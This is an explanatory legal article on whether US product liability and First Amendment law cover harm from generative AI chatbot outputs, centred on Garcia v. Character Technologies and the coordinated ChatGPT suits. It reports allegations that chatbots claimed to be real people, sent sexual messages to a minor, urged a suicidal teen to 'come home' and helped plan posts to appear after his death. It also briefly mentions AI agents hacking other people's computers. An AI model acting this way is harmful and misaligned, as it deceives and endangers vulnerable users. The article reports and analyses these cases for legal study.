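# Product liability for harm caused by the outputs of generative AI models

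## What must a person injured by a product prove?

Product liability is the branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that determines when the maker or seller of a product must pay for harm the product causes. American judges developed most of its rules in the twentieth century, in cases about bottles, power tools, cars and drugs. Claimants now invoke the same rules against companies that make or sell generative AI models, which produce new text, images, audio or code by sampling from patterns learned in training. Their complaints concern a model's outputs, meaning whatever it produces in response to a particular input, including any actions.

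An early example is Megan Garcia's suit, filed in October 2024, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out her allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Sewell was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app on which users exchange messages with chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and also with one described as a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months he could not go a day without the app. He withdrew from his family, left his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after an exchange in which the chatbot playing that character sent messages urging him to come home to her.

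Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the app, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on the conversational model LaMDA. Some of her allegations concerned what the messages said about sex and suicide. Others concerned the app itself, which she said did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and had characters that stuttered, "typed" and insisted that they were real people. The defendants replied that Character.AI was a service, not a product, and that the messages were protected speech. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Causation was also complicated because Sewell's therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, had attributed his troubles to social media.

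### Negligence and strict liability

Garcia pleaded both of the usual routes to compensation. One is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough to make it fair to hold the defendant responsible. The second requirement usually means that the defendant could have anticipated that sort of harm.

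A plaintiff may have difficulty proving that the defendant owed a duty of care when the injury is self-inflicted. In Florida, a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless it has taken that person into custody, as a hospital does. But Florida courts also find a duty when an activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant can control the risk. Garcia's negligence claim survived a motion to dismiss on that broader principle.

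Proving carelessness is harder still when the evidence is inside a factory. Gladys Escola, a California waitress, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded and cut her hand to the nerves. She could not identify any careless act by the bottler. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), the Supreme Court of California nonetheless upheld her jury verdict, under a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence when something in the defendant's control causes a kind of accident that does not ordinarily happen without negligence. Oddly, evidence of good testing helped her. An engineer for the bottle maker testified that the company tested about one bottle in 600 at 450 pounds per square inch, against a normal pressure below 50, and that the tests were "pretty near" infallible. The court reasoned that if defects were so easy to find, a bottler taking proper care would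 not have let one through.

Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the reasoning was roundabout. He argued that if juries could infer negligence no matter what the bottler proved about its precautions, the court was already imposing liability without fault and might as well do so openly. His reasons for the change were practical. A manufacturer can anticipate hazards and guard against them in ways the public cannot. It can also insure against injuries and spread the cost across all its customers, while the same cost may ruin one injured person. The injured person can hardly know enough about the manufacturing process to show what went wrong.

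Nineteen years later, Traynor wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court of California in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). William Greenman's wife had given him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe. While he was using it as a lathe, a piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had notified it too late of its breach of warranty, a defence from the law of sales. The court upheld his $65,000 verdict and held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when it puts an article on the market, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect in the article injures someone. The rule was meant to make manufacturers bear the cost of injuries, rather than people "powerless to protect themselves". Liability no longer depended on the terms of a sale or on a contract between the maker and the injured person.

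Under strict product liability, a person harmed by a defective product can hold its maker or seller liable without proving carelessness. The rule spread through section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, endorsed in 1965. Under that section, a commercial seller is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care" and even if the injured person bought nothing from it. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a legal casebook, reports that the vast majority of states have adopted this rule.

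Traynor's reasoning applies quite well to AI in one respect, since a chatbot user is no better able to inspect the model than Escola was to inspect the glass. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes an objection from John O. McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues that strict liability presumes courts can weigh all its consequences, and that it may discourage systems whose large benefits are unseen. Makers of cars and power tools could raise a similar objection. Part of the answer to them is that strict liability covers only defective products, not every harmful one.

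### Restatements and the states

According to the American Law Institute (2025), a Restatement is a clear formulation of the common law, written mainly for courts, that reflects the law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it. It is not a statute. According to Open Casebook, a library of free teaching texts, judges generally find Restatements persuasive and sometimes adopt a section as the law of their state.

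US tort law is mostly state law, and states have adopted different rules. Florida's highest court adopted section 402A in 1976. In 1998 the American Law Institute published a replacement, the product liability volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which sorts defects into three kinds and sets a separate standard for each. Courts have widely adopted the three categories but are less united on the rule for design defects, which requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability*, many states have also passed laws since the 1980s that limit what an injured person can recover. Two families with identical chat logs could therefore have claims of quite different strength, depending on where they live.

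### Product, defect, causation, harm

With those variations, a claimant in strict liability must generally prove that the defendant was in the business of selling the product, that the product was defective when the defendant sold it, that she suffered an injury, and that the defect caused it. Causation has the same two parts as in negligence. Claimants can recover chiefly for injury to people or damage to property. Courts are more reluctant to compensate a purely financial loss, such as lost revenue, so recoverable harm is easier to show in a claim over a death than in one over a failed business deal.

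Someone who sells a used car to a neighbour is not a commercial seller, so ordinary negligence rules apply. An accident does not prove that a product was defective. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car with no known defect.

A manufacturing defect is a departure of one unit from the product's intended design. The standard example is a cola bottle with a flaw in its glass, in a case of otherwise sound bottles. A design defect is a danger in the intended design, so every unit has it. Greenman's lathe would be an example, since his experts testified that its set screws were inadequate, so that normal vibration loosened the machine's grip on the wood, and that better fastenings were available. Courts use more than one test to decide whether a design is defective. Failure to warn means that instructions or warnings about a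 foreseeable risk are missing or inadequate. An example is an acidic drain cleaner with no warning on its label that it gives off poisonous gas when mixed with bleach.

A claimant who proves the wrong kind of defect can lose. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, which the CALI chapter reprints, a Texas builder said that the rear axle of his nearly new pickup had come loose and made the truck hit two parked cars. Ford said that the collision had broken the axle. The jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. The jurors might therefore have been faulting the design, and Texas law requires proof of a safer alternative for a design defect.

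### How a model produces an answer

Applying these categories to a chatbot requires some idea of how it works. The developer trains the model by running enormous quantities of text through a program with billions of adjustable numbers and changing those numbers until the program is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting model predicts text and does not contain a store of checked answers. The developer then fine-tunes it, training it further on chosen examples and on ratings of its answers, to make it more helpful and less likely to, for example, encourage self-harm. The deployer, which may be the same company, builds the model into a service and writes system instructions, which the model receives before each conversation and users normally do not see. On Character.AI, users could supply some of this material by giving a character a name, description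 and definition, although Garcia alleged that the company's own programming and training data mattered more.

When a user sends a message, the model takes in the instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, and computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A common formula is

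$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the "temperature", is a setting that the company can choose. Suppose that only two tokens are possible and that at $T=1$ their probabilities are 90% and 10%. At $T=2$ they become 75% and 25%, and at $T=0.5$ about 99% and 1%. The same question can thus get different answers from an unchanged model, and rare answers do turn up: a reply with a one in 100,000 chance will appear about ten times in a million conversations. Many services also run filters, separate programs that check the user's message or the draft answer and may block it or substitute a helpline number. Finally, companies update all of this. They can replace the model, the instructions or the filters without changing the name on the screen, so the system that a lawyer tests a year after an injury may not be the one that the injured person used.

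"The product" could mean the model, the app built on it or a single output, and the choice affects the claim. Garcia's complaint that users' ages were not checked concerns the app. Her complaint that the underlying language model was too humanlike concerns the model, and potentially every other service that uses it. The sexual messages are outputs, which no engineer individually wrote or approved. In 2025 the court allowed her product claims to continue to the extent that they arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it.

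The choice also affects who pays. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* the Supreme Court of California held that strict liability covers defects "regardless of their source". On that reasoning, if an app is a product, its deployer would struggle to escape liability by blaming a model it licensed from someone else. The model's supplier may also be liable. Under the Florida rule that Garcia relied on against Google, the maker of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective.

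### What a ruling, a settlement or a verdict establishes

The 2025 order in *Garcia* decided a motion to dismiss (in California, a demurrer), which is a request to end a case at the start. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers only whether they add up to a plausible legal claim. Granting the motion can amount to a ruling that the law offers no remedy even if everything alleged happened. Denying it means only that the plaintiff may go on to gather evidence, so the order does not establish that Character.AI was defective or that it caused a death. FIRE, a free-speech group critical of the decision, points out on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a denial immediately, so a doubtful ruling can stand for a long time. The law blogger Eric Goldman wrote in *Addiction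 Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that interim victories like Garcia's might prove to be false hope for plaintiffs, or might be the start of litigation that overwhelms the AI industry.

*Garcia* never reached a jury. In January 2026 the defendants agreed "in principle" to settle it, along with suits by other families in Colorado, New York and Texas (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The Florida court dismissed the case and, according to JURIST, gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or seek to reopen. The filings did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen*). A settlement does not decide fault, and a company may settle either because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid cost and publicity.

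Settlements respond to what happens in other cases, though secret terms make it hard to tell how much. CNA's *YouTube settles with teen averting new US addiction trial* (2026) describes a confidential deal reached three months after an unprecedented verdict in a similar social media case. The defendant's finances matter too. Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, which shows why a claimant might want to sue a larger company as well.

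A jury verdict goes further than either, because jurors have heard evidence from both sides. They decide whether this defendant's product was defective and whether it harmed this claimant. Their verdict sets no precedent, so another jury may decide differently about a similar product. A verdict can also be appealed. An appeal court upheld Greenman's verdict when his opponent appealed, while one court upheld Ledesma's and a higher court then overturned it.

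The product liability ruling in *Garcia* is one federal trial judge's prediction about Florida law. A state's highest court has the final say on that state's tort law, and a federal judge who hears a state-law claim must follow that court or, if it has not decided the question, predict what it would hold. An appellate decision would bind the lower courts beneath it. Other judges may find this trial court ruling persuasive, but none of them has to follow it.

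## Do US courts treat a chatbot as a product, a service or information?

Strict liability covers only products, so a company that persuades a judge that its chatbot is something else can end that part of a claim before anyone hears evidence about defects. AI companies can argue that a chatbot is a service, like a doctor's advice or a plumber's repair, which courts judge by asking whether the provider took reasonable care. They can also argue that its answers are information, which American courts mostly kept outside strict liability long before chatbots existed. Trial judges disagree about how either argument applies to software.

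### Mushroom guides and air charts

The best-known case on information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two mushroom enthusiasts consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, picked and ate wild mushrooms, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, saying that its descriptions of the deadliest species were misleading. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the publisher.

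The judges accepted that a book's paper and binding are a product, but not the ideas in it. They reasoned that product liability law had developed to deal with tangible things. They also worried that people might stop writing about activities that could injure readers if authors and publishers had to pay for errors that no amount of care would have caught. The court also rejected the enthusiasts' negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes.

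Two decisions by the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, have facts closer to those of the chatbot suits. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a mother blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide. The court ruled against her, declining to extend strict liability "to words or pictures". In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls killed in a Kentucky school shooting sued companies whose video games, websites and film they said had influenced the 14-year-old gunman. They also lost. The court accepted that a game cartridge or film cassette might be a product, but not that the content it communicated to the boy was one.

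At least one appeals court has applied similar reasoning to the output of a formula. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a New Jersey mother sued the foundation behind a risk-assessment tool that judges used when deciding whom to release before trial. Her son had been murdered, and the man accused of killing him was free at the time. The Third Circuit held that the tool was not a product, partly because information, guidance and recommendations are not products. The decision is not binding precedent and the tool was a simple statistical score, but the ruling still counts against the argument that a machine's recommendation differs in kind from a book's.

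The main exception concerns charts for pilots. In the 1980s, federal appeals courts repeatedly treated charts published by the company Jeppesen as products. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the numbers on the chart were correct, but it showed two views of the approach to Las Vegas at different scales, which could mislead a pilot. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), the chart wrongly indicated that a West Virginia airport had a full instrument landing system. Jeppesen even lost *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), where the flaw was in a government-designed landing procedure that its chart reproduced accurately.

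The *Winter* court distinguished a chart, which it considered a product, from a mushroom guide, which it did not. It reasoned that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, whereas a book on how to use a compass is pure thought and expression. The judges added in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be treated as a product.

The comparison is not entirely convincing. The mushroom guide and the air chart were both printed on paper and had errors in their content, and readers act on both. Perhaps the difference is that a pilot in cloud follows a chart almost mechanically, while a forager has time to check another book. If so, the distinction depends on how people use the information, and people use chatbots in both ways. They might ask for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, which is like consulting a chart, or what the Stoics thought about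 death, which is like reading a book.

### The Restatement's definition

Section 19 of the *Restatement (Third)* defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, also count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Services do not count, even commercial ones. The commentary approves of the courts' refusal to impose strict liability for false information and treats the chart cases as an exception. For software, it suggests an analogy to sales law, under which a mass-marketed program is a good and a program written for one customer is a service.

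By that analogy, ChatGPT looks like a product in some respects. OpenAI supplies much the same system to a very large number of people. A petition in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cites the company's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. No professional exercises judgement over each answer, the way a doctor does with each patient. In other respects ChatGPT looks like a service, because the model runs on the company's computers, users never receive a copy of it, the company keeps changing it, and each person gets a different answer.

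Traynor's reasons for strict liability seem to favour calling a chatbot a product. OpenAI can test the system and spread the cost of injuries across its customers, and a user can do neither. But a large publisher could also do both, and courts have not made publishers strictly liable for mistakes in what they publish. The policy argument therefore helps a claimant more against the objection that a chatbot is a service than against the objection that its output is information.

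US courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal. The article says it is unclear whether courts will extend strict liability to language models. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), who write about product liability for practising lawyers, see a change of mindset from service to product.

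Judges disagree about when to decide whether something is a product. According to the Restatement's commentary, this is a question of law for the court, which would allow a judge to settle it at the start. But in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, a tentative ruling by a California trial judge, McLaughlin (2023) treated it more like a question of fact. The claimants' allegation that the Uber app was a product was enough to get past a demurrer, and they could try to prove it later. Such a ruling lets a case proceed but gives little guidance on whether an app is a product.

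### The social media split

Judges first faced these questions on a large scale in suits against social media companies. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases*, young users alleged that the platforms had caused depression, anxiety, self-harm and eating disorders. Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled on a demurrer in October 2023 that the platforms were not products. But she let the users sue for negligence, holding that neither federal immunity nor the First Amendment barred that claim. She also allowed a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed what it knew.

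A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was handling the parallel federal cases in Northern California, considered the alleged defects one by one instead of classifying a whole platform at once. She asked whether each function was more like tangible property or more like ideas and expression. Parental controls, for instance, are fairly obviously comparable to the child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle. Under this approach, the same app can be a product for one claim and not for another. The approach is also compatible with a ruling such as *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), in which a California trial judge thought that Facebook, as a platform connecting its users, was more like a service, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms might be products.

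A product claim can fail even when plaintiffs frame it as a complaint about a feature. In *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025), parents complained that TikTok's and YouTube's tools for reporting dangerous videos were defective, because the companies left up videos of a choking "challenge" after people had reported them. A federal judge in California dismissed the product claims. A complaint that a reporting tool does not work is hard to separate from a complaint that the company reviewed a video and decided to keep it.

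In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided *K.G.M. v. Meta*, brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury awarded $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google, which owns YouTube. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a commentary on Californian law, calls the verdict a significant precedent and argues that California should go on to treat platform features as products. But the jury found the companies negligent in how they had designed their platforms. Kuhl's ruling had already removed the defective-product theory from the case, so the verdict is better evidence that a claimant can win without the platform being treated as a product.

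The classification therefore matters somewhat less than the companies argue in their motions, but it still matters. A claimant in negligence must prove carelessness, which strict liability does not require, and a duty of care. The duty requirement can defeat a whole class of claimants. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in autumn 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta, Google, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok.

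### How the *Garcia* court classified Character.AI

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had no binding decision on chatbots to follow when it considered Garcia's claims in May 2025. Section 402A, which Florida has adopted, does not define "product" and gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Judge Anne Conway therefore followed the method of Florida's Supreme Court, which looks at the purpose of strict liability and at decisions elsewhere before extending it. The state court had used that method to extend strict liability to protect injured bystanders in 1976 and to cover companies that lease out goods in 1994.

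Conway began with the rule that ideas, images and words are not products, citing *Watters*, *James* and a Connecticut case in which a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. She noted that courts had split over social media. She found *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court decision, decisive. A Lyft driver had hit the claimant, who said that Lyft's app was defective and had distracted the driver. Lyft argued that an app is not a product. The judge replied that ideas are not products but the tangible medium that delivers them is, and that this claim arose from the app, not from ideas in it.

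Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. She treated Garcia's complaints about sexual messages and remarks on suicide as being about content, and separated them from complaints about design, such as the missing age checks, the human mannerisms and the lack of a reporting mechanism. She wrote that what the characters said may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but that those interactions "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She concluded that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

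The authorities behind this are fairly weak. *Brookes* is one trial judge's decision. Conway also cited *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), which treated a dating app's lack of age checks as a design choice, but that was a recommendation, and the parties ended the case before any district judge adopted it. *Brookes* was also an easier case, because an app can distract a driver whatever its words mean. The idea of a "tangible medium" suits a cassette better than it suits a chatbot running on a remote server.

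The sentence about what made the interactions possible is the weakest step, because it describes a cause, which does not tell us whether something is a product. The gunman in *James* needed cartridges to play his games, yet the Sixth Circuit did not let the parents use the cartridges as a basis for suing over the games' ideas. A sounder reason for letting Garcia continue would be that some of her proposed fixes, such as age checks, would have protected a child regardless of what the characters said. She would still have had to prove that an age check would have protected Sewell. He was 14, and until August 2024 app stores rated Character.AI as suitable from the age of 12, so a check that only enforced the rating would have let him in.

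Some lawyers read the order more broadly than its wording allows. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says the order confirms that design-centred analysis extends from social media to standalone AI systems. AI Standard of Care, an anonymous website, goes further and says that courts are already treating AI as a product subject to strict liability. Conway rejected the argument that software can never be a product, but she did not hold that a language model is one, or that each of its outputs is.

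### Google as the maker of a component

Google did not run the app, but Garcia argued that it had supplied a component. Conway first ruled that Google had not supplied anything if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. She compared this to a case in which a drug company did not become a supplier of a rival's drug just because the rival had copied its label.

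But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of Character.AI, and that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google". She said the product could not have existed without the cloud computing and specialised chips Google provided. Conway found that these allegations, if true, showed substantial participation by Google in building its models into the app. Conway contrasted the case with a 2006 decision of the same court, which found no substantial participation by a car-seat maker that designed its seats together with Saturn.

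The allegation about chips could worry cloud companies, because many AI companies rent computing power from them. It would be odd if supplying that power were enough to make a company a manufacturer. But Conway relied on the allegation in combination with the claim about the models, and she described it as a "considerable level of involvement". A developer that licenses a model to a chatbot company and helps adapt it has more reason for concern under the order.

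The ruling's treatment of expression also contains a tension. Garcia argued that the component made the app defective because the model's "anthropomorphic nature" led Sewell to read too much into its words. Conway accepted this. But a language model is humanlike mainly in what it writes, so she allowed a way of talking to count as a defect on the component claim, even though she excluded claims about expression some pages later.

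Conway also allowed Garcia's claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, a claim that did not depend on Google having made anything. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia alleged that Google's staff had reported on the dangers of LaMDA, and that Google tailored its cloud services to the start-up, with which it had close ties. Conway distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court refused to hold platforms liable for helping the Islamic State, because those platforms had offered the group only what they offered everyone.

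No appeals court reviewed these rulings. In July 2025, the trial court refused to certify an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A settlement ended the case in January 2026.

### When the alleged defect is what the model says

*Garcia* best supports claims about age checks. Many later suits are about how a chatbot answered an adult, or answered a teenager without any claim that the company should have excluded them. The table sorts some of Garcia's allegations by whether a jury could judge them without reading the messages, and compares that with how the Florida court treated them.

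| Allegation | Could a jury judge it without reading the messages? | Treatment in *Garcia* |
|---|---|---|
| The app did not confirm users' ages | Yes | Design of the app |
| Users could not exclude indecent content | Partly, since jurors must know that such content appeared | Design of the app |
| Characters stuttered and said "Uhm" | No | Design of the app |
| Characters insisted that they were real people | No | Deceptive conduct under Florida's consumer-protection law |
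| Characters sent sexual messages and remarks about suicide | No | Content |

The distinction is unclear for the entries in the middle of the table. A character's stutter and its remarks about suicide are both text. If they differ because the company chose to make its characters stutter in general, a claimant can reply that the company's training also determined how its characters generally talk about suicide.

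Mathias Habib's case is a hard one for the *Garcia* line of cases. Mathias, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his father is suing OpenAI in San Francisco. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the suit alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, brought up existential ideas unprompted, and romanticised the deaths of ancient figures such as Seneca. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that, by his father's count, "eudaimonia", the Greek idea of a flourishing life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

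The thoughts about Seneca help OpenAI's case because they are clearly ideas, and the same ones are in any library. On a strict reading of *Winter* and *James*, the family could not base a product claim on them. The family could answer that it objects to how the system behaved towards a child who had said he was suicidal. Unlike a book, a program can sometimes detect that its user is in danger. The suit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it agreed to help him schedule posts to appear after his death.

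A chatbot's developer influences how often it produces certain kinds of sentences but, unlike an author, does not decide what each sentence says. Suppose a company tests 10,000 conversations in which a user mentions suicide, and the model encourages suicide in 50 of them. Suppose also that different training would cut that number to five. A jury asked about the difference between 50 and five would be judging a property of the system, much as it might judge how often a brake fails.

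Somebody must still read the 50 replies and decide that they are encouragement, so the jury would still be judging ideas. The same was true of the air charts, because nobody could tell that Jeppesen's West Virginia chart was defective without reading what it said about the airport. The chart cases suggest that courts can treat wrong content as a defect when people rely on it as they would rely on an instrument. That would help a user who asked a chatbot for a dosage and got a lethal one, and perhaps one who photographed a mushroom and asked whether it was safe to eat. It would help the Habibs much less, because people don't rely on a conversation about the Stoics in that way.

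The *Garcia* line probably does not hold in its present form. A court that applied it strictly would reject most claims about harmful answers, even predictable ones, while accepting every claim about the model's tendencies would leave little of the rule about ideas, at least for chatbots. Judges may end up asking whether the claimant's proposed fix would require the company to suppress an idea, or only to add a safeguard such as an age check or a way to end the conversation. That test would at least sort the easy cases, but it overlaps with the constitutional free-speech argument, which Conway left open.

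A deception claim does not depend on whether the app is a product. It requires a deceptive or unfair practice that caused actual damage. Conway let Garcia pursue one under Florida's consumer-protection law, based on characters that insisted they were real people. Such a claim directly concerns what the characters said, but it covers only falsehoods and unfairness, and much of what families object to in these conversations was neither a factual claim nor a lie.

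### The ChatGPT cases

The largest group of chatbot suits is in San Francisco. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI that claimants had filed in four California counties. The claimants who sought coordination had argued that it would avoid inconsistent rulings in a field with few appellate decisions. OpenAI supported the petition, while claimants Matthew Raine and First County Bank opposed it. The order stayed the cases and barred further proceedings on pleading challenges until a trial judge took over, which postponed any decision on whether ChatGPT is a product.

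The group had grown to about two dozen suits by July, when claimants' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him, according to The San Francisco Focal. Most accuse OpenAI of strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI has argued in its filings that ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that the company made deliberate design decisions that put emotional intimacy above safety, and that these decisions are product defects. The Focal still described the choice between product and service as a central question in the litigation.

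Schulman does not have to follow Kuhl's ruling on social media. He could adopt it and let the families proceed only with their negligence claims, or he could assess the chatbot feature by feature, as the federal court did with social media. His decision could eventually go to the state's First Appellate District, which Murphy's order designated as the reviewing court. A published decision there would bind trial judges throughout California, unless another appellate district disagreed.

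A federal judge might decide the question first. *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His estate's suit includes a strict liability claim and alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A separate state case concerns his mother's death. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal suit until the state case was resolved, as OpenAI had wanted. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, the Daily Journal (2026) reported. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product, but two courts may now have to answer that question under California law.

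Google has raised a similar defence in San Jose, where a father is suing it over his son's suicide. In a May 2026 motion, it argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The argument has some force, because a claimant must normally show that the defect existed when the product left the seller, and a chatbot's reply does not exist until a user prompts it. But if the model was likely to produce such a reply from the beginning, the claimant can argue that this tendency was the defect, just as a car prone to skidding is defective before anyone brakes.

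Florida may produce the next test of Conway's approach. In autumn 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court there to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company denied that ChatGPT can be considered a product, "much less a defective one", and said that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. The argument about factual information applies the reasoning in *Winter* to chatbots. It is harder for claimants to answer than the argument in *Garcia*, because the complaint in that case included missing age checks, which adult users do not need.

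States have also begun to sue. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the suits share counsel and long identical passages, and that many of the accusations resemble claims that Meta settled in August.

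### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the classification by statute. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would define AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and breach of an express warranty. A deployer could also be liable, for instance if it substantially modified the system. If the bill passed, OpenAI could no longer defeat a claim by arguing that ChatGPT is a service, but it could still argue that the claim violated the First Amendment, which Congress cannot override.

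The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. AI Standard of Care suggests that the bill may guide courts even if it fails. That seems optimistic, because a judge could just as well conclude that if Congress needed a new statute to make AI systems products, they are not products now.

Senators have since turned their attention to AI agents that break into other people's computers. In autumn 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would adopt part of that idea by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).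 A company whose systems a model had hacked would then have a claim without having to show that the model was a product. The Act might not help the family of a user who died after talking to a chatbot, because the user is not obviously a third party.

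## Does free-speech law block claims over what a model says?

AI companies can also defend themselves under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech from government restriction. This defence does not depend on whether a chatbot is a product, and it can defeat negligence and deception claims as well as strict liability claims. In Garcia's case, Character Technologies relied on older suits that blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song and Dungeons & Dragons for suicides. Its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference," according to Courthouse News.

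The First Amendment can apply even when a grieving parent sues a private company, because a court that orders the company to pay damages is using the power of the state, and the threat of damages can silence people as effectively as a fine. The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it overturned a libel award. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a father had won millions of dollars from a church whose members picketed near his son's military funeral. An appeals court reversed the award, and the Supreme Court also ruled for the church because the signs addressed matters of public concern, even though the picketing had added to the father's grief.

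### The right to receive speech

Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights. Character Technologies' argument did not depend on the chatbot having rights, because the company relied on its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes. The Supreme Court protected this kind of right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the American recipients, not those of the foreign publishers.

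People can ordinarily assert only their own rights in court. Judge Conway made an exception, allowing Character Technologies to assert its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young men who were barred from buying beer. Garcia wanted to restrict what the company could offer its users, and those users were not in court to object.

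The company still had to show that its users were receiving speech. It compared its chatbots to video games and social media, both of which the Supreme Court has protected, but Conway said the company had not explained how its chatbots were like them. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot.

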